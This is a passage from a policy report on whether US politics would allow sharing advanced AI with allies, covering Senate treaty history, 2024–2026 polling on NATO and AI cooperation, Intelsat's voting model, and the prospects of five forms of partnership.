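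### How far the record can guide

Eight treaties are a small sample, and all eight were contested, whereas most treaties pass quietly. Presidents seldom submit treaties they expect the Senate to reject, so nobody knows how many proposals to limit sovereignty were abandoned before reaching it. Most of the senators who cast these votes have retired or died, and their successors have never voted on an AI treaty.

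Unlike the subjects of most of these treaties, AI belongs to companies rather than governments. The closest match is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the American chemical industry lobbied for despite the inspections, partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Republicans would find it harder to call an allied AI treaty an attack on American business if the leading AI companies asked for it, but Democrats might also hesitate if the companies opposed it.

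A serious accident could quickly change senators' opinions in either direction. They might decide that they needed allies' help to control AI, or they might react as they did to the atomic spy cases and share less.

Speed is the greatest difficulty. The Senate approved the chemical weapons convention more than four years after the United States signed it. A definition of a dangerous AI model would be out of date after such a delay, so a workable treaty would need a joint commission that could revise the rules without a new vote. Senators have guarded against such revisions. One condition on New START required the president to consult the Foreign Relations Committee's leaders before the treaty's joint commission discussed significant changes, so that senators could judge whether a change needed their consent. Inhofe likewise objected that, if the Senate approved the disability convention,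 UN officials might later alter it by "clarifications".

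## What do Americans think about allies and sharing advanced technology?

No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether allies should have a vote over American AI, join a project to build it, or receive some of the profits. Pollsters have asked often about NATO and occasionally about developing AI with other countries. Views on one of these subjects are weak evidence of views on the others, since a voter can like NATO, think its other members contribute too little, and have no opinion on AI.

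### Are alliances good for the United States?

Most Americans think so, although Republican support for NATO has slipped.

| Question | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO membership is good for the US (AP-NORC, all adults) | 61% (February) | 57% (March) | 70% (February) |
| Favourable view of NATO (Reagan Institute, all adults) | 62% (May) | 62% (June) | 63% (June) |
| Keep or increase the commitment to NATO (Chicago Council, Republicans only) | 68% | 59% | 55% |

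AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,100 to 1,230 adults for each survey and offered "neither good nor bad" as an answer. Its 2026 survey came a month after Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, and the threat may have made some people value the alliance more.

The Republican figures come from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that has polled on foreign policy since 1974. Its *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (2026) reports that 68% of all adults, including 86% of Democrats, wanted to keep or increase the commitment to NATO. The Council polled 1,038 people on 5–8 June 2026. The overall figure was 73% in May 2025.

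In the same June poll, 66% of Republicans said alliances benefit the United States, up from 55% in 2024. When asked about the European alliance, 36% of Republicans said it made no difference to America's position in the world, and only about one in ten said it made the country weaker.

The newest survey, the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), found that Americans' ratings of their allies had fallen across the board. It polled 2,508 adults just after the midterms. Positive ratings of Britain fell from 86% to 78% in a year, and those of Canada from 84% to 73%, according to Javan Online, an Iranian news site relaying Fox News Digital. Support for using force to defend a NATO ally fell from 76% to 68%.

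### How far can one poll be trusted?

The Reagan Institute's *Summer Survey 2026* (2026) found that 56% of Republicans would support leaving NATO, compared with 23% of Democrats. The institute, part of Ronald Reagan's presidential foundation, surveyed 1,555 adults from 26 May to 3 June. Within a week, the Chicago Council found that 55% of Republicans wanted to keep or increase the US commitment to NATO.

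Some of the gap probably comes from differences in method. The Reagan Institute asked people to support or oppose one proposal, and respondents tend to go along with whatever is proposed. The Chicago Council let respondents choose between raising, keeping and cutting the commitment. Only 15% of the Reagan sample were independents, so the institute probably counted many people who lean towards a party as Republicans or Democrats.

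But answers also conflict within the Reagan survey. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 63% would support leaving NATO, yet 61% said that staying in matters to American security and prosperity (Reagan Institute, 2026), and 69% would support using force to defend a NATO ally. Many people evidently hold both views, so a senator could cite public support for either.

### Do allies pay enough?

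Recent surveys only indirectly measure what Americans think about sharing advanced technology with allies. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) invited written comments, one 71-year-old independent said he was "sick of being suckered paying for freeloader countries". Comments like his show that some Americans have this complaint, but not how many.

In June 2026 the Reagan Institute read people five reasons to stay in NATO and asked whether each made them more likely to support membership. The most persuasive, at 66%, was that allies strengthen America's defence industry and give it more access to military manufacturing and technology. The least persuasive, at 60%, was that allies had raised their defence spending at America's insistence. The gap is small, but the result is encouraging for allies such as the Netherlands and South Korea, whose factories American AI companies already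 need. It is less encouraging for allies that want to receive American technology.

Americans seem to answer differently about troops in Europe when pollsters mention that Europeans could take on more of their own defence. In the Chicago Council's June poll, 60% wanted to keep or increase the number of American troops in Germany and 34% wanted to reduce or withdraw them. The Reagan Institute told people that some favoured more troops in Europe to deter Russia, while others wanted fewer troops and for Europeans to take on more of their own defence. In that poll, 46% chose fewer and 43% chose more, with almost no difference between the parties.

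However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the cost, because the Reagan Institute did not offer the option of keeping troop numbers the same, which more than half of the Chicago Council's respondents had chosen.

The Reagan Institute asked the same people two questions about Greenland. A majority supported pursuing the island when pollsters gave critical minerals and access to the Arctic as the reasons. Only 33% wanted to try to acquire it when pollsters added that it belonged to a NATO ally and argued that America already had the access it needed.

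### Should the United States share AI with them?

For each kind of sharing, the nearest question that pollsters have asked is some way from the real one.

| Kind of sharing | Nearest question | Result | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ease limits on selling advanced technology to China, in return for minerals and farm purchases (2026) | 48% support, 44% oppose | China is a rival, and the deal includes a payment |
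| Part-ownership | None found | | |
| Joint development | Develop AI with a broad coalition, with the closest allies, or alone (2025) | 42%, 19%, 14% | No mention of cost, ownership or secrets |
| Binding say | Consult major allies before major foreign policy decisions, or decide alone (2025) | 60% consult, 21% alone | Washington can consult an ally and then ignore it |
| Gain-sharing | Increase or decrease spending on foreign aid (2026) | 28% increase, 39% decrease | Aid comes from taxes and goes mostly to poorer countries |

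The most useful question, on joint development, comes from a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. Gallup interviewed 3,128 adults online in April and May 2025, according to the non-profit information service Candid. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans preferred a broad coalition. Even among Republicans, the more sceptical party, only 19% wanted America to work alone, which was the option closest to refusing to share.

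Those respondents were not told who would pay, who would own the result or whether an ally might leak it. A quarter chose none of the three options. They also answered a year before Washington cut allies off from Anthropic's models. Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. The summary in its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers how people use AI, whether they trust it and how they want workers trained, but gives no new figure on allies. An academic survey by Zhang and Dafoe in *Artificial Intelligence* covered attitudes to international cooperation, but it came out in 2019, before most Americans had used a chatbot.

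Many of the people who want partners also want America to stay ahead of them. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% thought it extremely or very important for America to be the world leader, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. Among Republicans, 54% thought it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. People can have both partners and a lead as long as the allies accept a junior role. If an ally asked for equal access to the best models, people would have to choose, and no pollster has asked which they would prefer.

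Pew interviewed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, while foreigners were still barred from Fable 5. The published results compare America only with China. In them, 36% thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought America was.

#### Selling technology

In the Reagan Institute's June poll, 61% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats supported easing limits on advanced technology sales to China, even though the question said the technology could have military uses. Trump was seeking deals with China at the time, which probably explains some of the Republican support. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republican voters object to selling advanced technology abroad. They seem willing to sell it if America gets something in return, and voters who would accept such a deal with China would presumably accept one with Japan.

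Fear of misuse could reduce support for sharing AI with allies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which backed the GAIN AI Act, surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 83% were very or somewhat concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals might exploit advanced AI. The question did not mention allies, but an opponent of sharing could argue that an ally might leak a model to such groups.

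#### Giving allies a say

In July 2025, the Chicago Council surveyed 2,148 adults and found the highest support for consulting allies since it first asked the question half a century ago, when support was 51%. Democrats preferred consultation by 74% to 10%, and Republicans by 43% to 38%. After the midterms, 69% of Americans said the president should need Congress's approval before launching a sustained military campaign, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). It is unknown whether they would also want him to need approval from an ally such as Britain.

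*Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2025) reports a survey of 1,022 adults on who should be most responsible for regulating advanced technology. Five per cent chose international organisations, 21% the federal government and 26% a group of specialist researchers, while about a third picked none of the options. Respondents could pick only one answer and allied governments were not listed, so the result is weaker evidence against giving allies a vote than the 5% figure suggests.

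#### Sharing the profits

Americans' views on foreign aid are a poor guide to their views on sharing AI's gains with allies, because most allies are rich. But YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026), a survey of 1,104 adults in late May, found that more Americans want to cut spending abroad than to raise it. Pew found that 51% expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans). People who expect a wider gap may not want to pay to close it, and any such payment would compete with proposals to give Americans a stake in AI profits.

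Opinion on AI is also easy to move. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39% of respondents in the Gallup survey supported developing AI weapons that act without human control, but 53% did if other countries built them first. A campaign for or against sharing AI with allies could plausibly shift opinion as much.

### Do Republicans follow Trump on alliances?

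Between November 2025 and June 2026, support for leaving NATO rose 14 points among MAGA Republicans and two points among other Republicans, according to the Reagan Institute. Trump was threatening to leave the alliance during those months. An Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 also found that Republicans who mainly support Trump and those who mainly support the party differed in their views on NATO. The center's analyst, Shawn Patterson Jr., noted that the subgroups were small.

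These surveys cannot show that Trump changed anyone's mind, because people who already disliked NATO may be more likely to join his movement. An experiment can test this by telling a random half of the respondents what he thinks. In a similar experiment, described in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump backed a liberal policy and others that he backed a conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics tended to follow him in either direction.

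Most of the policies in that study were domestic. No comparable experiment on allies' access to AI appears to exist, so nobody can say how many points Trump's endorsement would shift public support. But few people have firm opinions on the subject, and the 2019 result suggests that people without them are the most open to a leader's influence.

Polls on Iran give a rough idea of how much naming Trump in a question matters. In November, 45% of adults in the Reagan survey approved of "the U.S. military actions taken against Iran this year." In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same week, 26% approved of the way Trump was handling Iran. The 19-point gap is not all due to his name, since a person can approve of the strikes and think he has managed the war badly.

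The share of Republicans who believe alliances benefit America rose by 11 points from 2024 to 2026, even as Trump attacked allies as freeloaders. The Chicago Council suggests that Republicans may have been reacting to allies' promises to spend more. If so, Trump's supporters can warm to allies once he appears to have won something from them, which would help a president persuade those supporters to back an AI deal with allies.

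### What decided the midterms?

The cost of living mattered most to voters in November 2026, and the Iran war came close behind. The Washington Post's survey of more than 90,000 voters, conducted by the research organisation NORC and its partners, found that nearly nine in ten considered the cost of living a major or crucial factor. Gulf News' *Republicans face leadership crisis as Democrats gain tools to challenge Trump's agenda* reports that more than half named the economy and jobs among their main concerns, and over a third named Iran as an important issue.

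That last figure looks far lower than the 74% of voters in the exit polls who called the war a major or crucial factor, but far more people will agree that an issue mattered than will name it as a priority. Responsible Statecraft reported that voters in six swing states also ranked ending the war third, behind the cost of living and jobs, in a late October poll for NetChoice, a technology trade group.

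Neither alliances nor AI appears among the leading concerns in these polls. Some allies refused to help in the war, but pollsters mainly asked voters whether attacking Iran was right and how the war had affected prices. Nobody elected in November can claim a mandate on sharing AI, though a new senator can fairly claim one to end the war or lower the cost of living.

### Do voters constrain politicians?

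Americans hardly think about giving allies access to advanced AI or developing it jointly with them. The public mostly likes alliances and prefers working with partners on AI to working alone, but it did not vote on either issue. Nothing suggests that voters wanted Lutnick's June 2026 ban, and organised groups rather than voters began the opposition to Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel.

Voters could resist giving allies a binding say over advanced AI or a share of its gains, since opponents could describe such plans as a foreign veto or as money sent abroad. In 2006, similar attacks quickly forced Dubai Ports World to give up its operations at American ports. Republican politicians have more to fear from such a campaign than Democrats do, because their voters are split almost evenly on whether to consult allies at all.

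For now, though, the resistance comes mainly from officials and organised groups. No poll yet shows that the public opposes sharing AI with allies, and supporters of sharing can cite only the Gallup question from 2025.

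## Which forms of partnership could pass in Washington?

Americans who favour working with allies on AI mostly argue from self-interest. The State Department makes the broadest case. When ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains in November 2026, the department said that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone" (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the official behind the declaration, said the signatories would tell each other where their supply chains depend too much on one source (Business Today, *Nvidia chip row effect?*). He expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The Dutch signature would matter most, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips.

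Helberg's argument covers energy and industrial sites as well as chips. The best reply is that the United States can buy all of these, and neither ASML nor TSMC has asked for a vote over an American AI company in return. Energy and land are weaker grounds than chips for giving allies votes, because allies such as South Korea are already paying for power plants on American soil. Needing allied suppliers is therefore a good reason to keep them friendly and help them guard their factories, but a poor reason to give them votes.

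The second argument is that unreliable supply sends customers to China. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats made it in August 2026, and David Sacks made a version of it in 2025 when he opposed limits on chip sales. Sceptics can reply that Europe's leaders responded to the June cut-off by asking for American models, not Chinese ones. That is less convincing for private companies, since a German start-up can download a strong Chinese model for free. Even if the senators are right, their argument supports only steadier sales.

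The warning that excluded allies will build rivals is more common abroad than among American politicians. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian company Cohere gave it in 2026, and the history of rockets supports him. In the early 1970s Washington agreed to launch two Franco-German satellites, called Symphonie, only if their owners agreed not to use them commercially. Europe then built its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later won about half of the world's commercial launches. Europe also wanted to sell launches to Intelsat, the international body that ran the main satellite network, according to Pelton (2025) in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*.

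A sceptic would answer that Ariane took most of a decade to build, and that a senator who expects AI to transform warfare within five years need not worry about a competitor that is ten years away. Allies could obstruct the United States sooner by refusing to export chipmaking machines, but that would hurt their own companies and invite American retaliation.

### Intelsat: a vote that American politics accepted

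Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites, gave allies binding votes over a technology in which the United States led. Its legal basis was the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, in which Congress told the president to arrange for foreign participation. The act also created a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States, but kept it under American control. Every director and officer had to be a US citizen, the president appointed three of the 15 directors, and foreigners could hold no more than a fifth of the shares sold to the general public.

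The founding agreement, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), opened for signature on 20 August 1964. It set each member's votes equal to its share of the costs, which the negotiators estimated at $200 million in total.

| Member | Votes | Share of the $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | $122 million |
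| 15 European states, including Britain (8.4%), France and West Germany (6.1% each) | 30.5% | $61 million |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75% | $5.5 million |
| Japan | 2% | $4 million |

The American share of the votes could not fall below half while this agreement lasted. Later members could take at most 17% of the votes together, and the founders would give up votes in proportion to their shares, so the United States would keep at least 83% of its original 61%, or about 50.6%. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) gives the starting share as 60.1%, which looks like a mistake because the shares in the treaty's annex add up to 100 only if the American share is 61.

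Nothing could pass without the United States, but on 14 matters it also needed 12.5 percentage points of support from others. These included budgets, large contracts, launches and the choice of satellite. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so a united Europe could block a decision. But for some decisions about the first global network, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. If the three non-European allies sided with Washington, Europe could delay a satellite contract by two months but not stop it.

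American negotiators had insisted on including those three countries to counterbalance the Europeans, according to Forethought. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Besides votes, allies received revenue in proportion to the shares they paid for, and contracts in roughly the same proportion when their companies' bids matched the competition. They could also use inventions from jointly financed work without paying royalties. The agreement excluded inventions related to rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads.

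### Why Congress agreed, and how the arrangement ended

Congress approved the 1962 act by wide margins, and the House accepted the final text by 372 votes to 10, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 194*. The main fight was about private power. According to the Senate history page *Turning point*, ten liberal Democrats in the Senate objected to entrusting public policy to a semi-private company. They talked for weeks to prevent a vote. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, asked whether the Senate would "continue to dawdle". According to Time's *The Congress*, the two Soviet cosmonauts then in orbit made his plea more compelling. His motion to end the debate passed by 63 to 27, three votes more than it needed.

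Senators showed little worry about foreign influence. They voted 56 to 19 against an amendment from Albert Gore of Tennessee that would have put the State Department in charge of all foreign agreements (Voteview).

The Cold War explains much of this. The Soviet Union was ahead in launching people and large payloads, but the United States led in communications satellites and wanted a quick victory that would impress developing countries. The United States also needed foreign consent, because a satellite call from New York to Paris needs a ground station in France.

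However, Congress never voted on the allies' shares. The president made the 1964 agreement under the 1962 act, without sending it to the Senate as a treaty. *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989) concludes that such an agreement has the same legal force as a treaty. Intelsat therefore shows that Congress will authorise a partnership before anyone has written its voting rules, but it is weaker evidence that Congress would approve the rules themselves.

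The American share then declined, as both sides had expected. The United States had secured favourable early terms by promising to renegotiate them. From 1973, new agreements capped its votes at 40% and began to transfer management away from Comsat. By 1996 Comsat's share had fallen to 19%, still the largest, according to GAO.

American support weakened as well. For about two decades, regulators had made American telephone companies use one satellite circuit for each new cable circuit, which guaranteed Intelsat business. They dropped that rule in the 1980s, when private companies could compete with Intelsat.

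The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) described Intelsat as an organisation that the United States "can influence, but not control". The committee's bill would have barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised, and would have required the United States to leave if Intelsat refused. Congress enacted a version in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company the next year. Allies had held votes in Intelsat for 37 years, but Congress could still use access to the American market to end the arrangement.

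### Where the satellite comparison fails

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for building AGI, mainly because it combined American control with real allied influence. They also note that AI has far greater military uses than satellites, and that governments controlled more of the early satellite technology than they control of AI. The armed forces could build separate satellites for secret messages, but it is much harder to separate a civilian AI model from a military one when the same system can write a hospital's letters and find security flaws in a power company's software.

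Ownership is a larger obstacle than the paper suggests. When Congress set up a new company in 1962, it won over the telephone industry by reserving half the shares for it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already own their models, and making them hand the work to an international body would start a property dispute before anyone discussed allies' voting rights.

A similar stake in an AI company would also cost much more. Allies bought 39% of Intelsat for $78 million. SoftBank paid more than $30 billion for about 11% of OpenAI, and at that price 39% of the company would cost over $100 billion.

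MacAskill's follow-up for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, keeps the Intelsat design and stresses political feasibility. Under his draft, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project. The American majority might reassure senators, but AI companies, their investors and most Republicans would probably unite against the ban.

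Allies have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites, because AI companies depend on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, while the United States could have built its satellites alone. Forethought expects this dependence to win allies better terms but also to slow the talks. It adds that the allies' advantage could end if America built its own chip industry or bought enough chips first.

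The way Europe negotiated may be the most useful lesson. According to Pelton, American officials first considered a separate deal with each country, but the Europeans bargained together and insisted on an international organisation. In the tariff disputes of 2025, by contrast, Japan, South Korea and the EU each settled separately.

### How the five kinds of sharing compare

The chances below are judgements, since no ally has formally asked for most of these arrangements.

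| Kind | Chance of approval | Likely opponents | Likely price | Route | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | High, but late for the newest models | Intelligence officials, China hawks | Following American security rules and export controls | Commerce, or a statute with published criteria | Weak without a statute |
| Part-ownership | High for small stakes, very low for control | Security officials, rival bidders | Investment in America, American managers | The company, then CFIUS | Strong |
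| Joint development | Fair for Britain and Australia, lower for others | Officials who guard military secrets, restrainers | Stricter secrecy laws, a share of the cost | The annual defence act and an agreement between governments | Moderate |
| Binding say | Very low over companies' models, low in a new joint body | Most Republicans, AI companies | An American majority and a national security exception | A statute authorising an agreement | Moderate |
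| Gain-sharing | Very low for tax revenue, high for investment returns | AI companies, the labour left | Capital paid in advance | Congress, or a private contract | Weak for public money, stronger for contracts |

Allied access to advanced AI has good prospects because hardly anyone in Washington defended a lasting ban in 2026. Lutnick withdrew his controls after 18 days, and members of both parties criticised how he had imposed them. But because he imposed them by letter, a later secretary could do the same. Congress could make that harder with a clause in the defence act requiring notice, published reasons and a right of appeal.

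Shares are safer for an ally to rely on than a licence, because shares are property. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI caused no political fight. Nippon Steel bought all of U.S. Steel only after 18 months of opposition and after accepting an American government veto. An ally that wanted a board seat at an AI laboratory should expect stricter conditions than SoftBank faced but looser ones than Nippon Steel accepted.

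The prospects for joint development look fairly good, because Congress backed AUKUS and the pact survived a change of president. The rating is no higher because the three AUKUS countries took almost five years to announce their first signature project. Japan would probably have to show that its new security-clearance system works before it got similar treatment.

Senators' reaction to Britain's atomic veto in 1947 is a better guide than Intelsat to whether Washington would give allies a binding say, because the veto concerned a weapon. An ally that wants a vote would do better to propose a body for work that no American company already owns, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. If the United States and its allies created a testing centre the size of Britain's, at about $80 million a year, on Intelsat's terms, Washington would pay about $49 million and hold 61% of the votes. It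 would control a centre eight times the size of its own. Allies would pay $31 million and could together block a budget or a testing standard, but they could not stop a company from releasing a model.

Among the forms of partnership, gain-sharing has the clearest price for allies. Japan must put up all the money for projects in America and will keep 10% of the later profits. Intelsat gave its members far better terms, sharing revenue in proportion to their contributions, but they also had to pay first. There is no comparable American precedent for giving an ally a share it did not buy, and Senators Sanders and Kelly have already proposed spending AI companies' money on Americans.

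### Will the resistance pass with Trump?

Trump's critics have some evidence that the resistance comes from him. His commerce secretary cut off every ally by letter, his officials asked companies to keep new models from British testers, and he has mixed technology deals with unrelated tariff disputes. Judging by the letter from Gillibrand and her colleagues, a Democratic president taking office in January 2029 would probably consult allies more before acting.

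Presidents before Trump also restricted allies. Truman signed the law that ended atomic cooperation with Britain, Congress barred exports of the F-22 while Clinton was president, and Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel and capped chip sales to Poland and Portugal. Trump then approved the steel purchase and kept AUKUS. A change of president should improve access and joint research, because both depend heavily on the executive. It would do much less to give allies a binding say, because none of the Republican camps in the Senate supports one and Democrats have not asked for one.

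### Will it grow as AI becomes more powerful?

This claim is more troubling for allies because it does not depend on who wins elections. Washington already restricts models according to what they can do. Officials worried most about Mythos's hacking abilities, and Biden's unused chip rule would have controlled only the most powerful closed models. If future systems could design weapons, officials in either party would have stronger reasons not to share them.

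Atomic history suggests that a technology's power alone does not determine whether Congress will share it. In 1946 Congress withheld the secrets of the atomic bomb, but in 1958 it let the president share designs for hydrogen bombs, which were far more destructive. By then the Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bomb and Britain had shown that it could build one, so secrecy offered less protection and an ally's help was more valuable.

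Danger can also lead rivals to cooperate on safety. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). An emergency channel discussed in September was not yet working. If Washington will discuss testing with Beijing, it would find it hard to justify refusing to do the same with London.

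For the next few years, the claim is probably right about the newest models, since no ally can yet match them. Allies will likely get each model only after American agencies and companies have had time to use it. A delay of weeks would matter little to a hospital but could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers already had the model.

The American lead also affects when allies should bargain. In 1964 American negotiators expected their lead in satellites to shrink, so they accepted less influence later in return for control early on. If today's negotiators expect the American lead in AI to grow, they have less reason to make a similar trade, and an ally that also expects the lead to grow should ask for voting rights soon.
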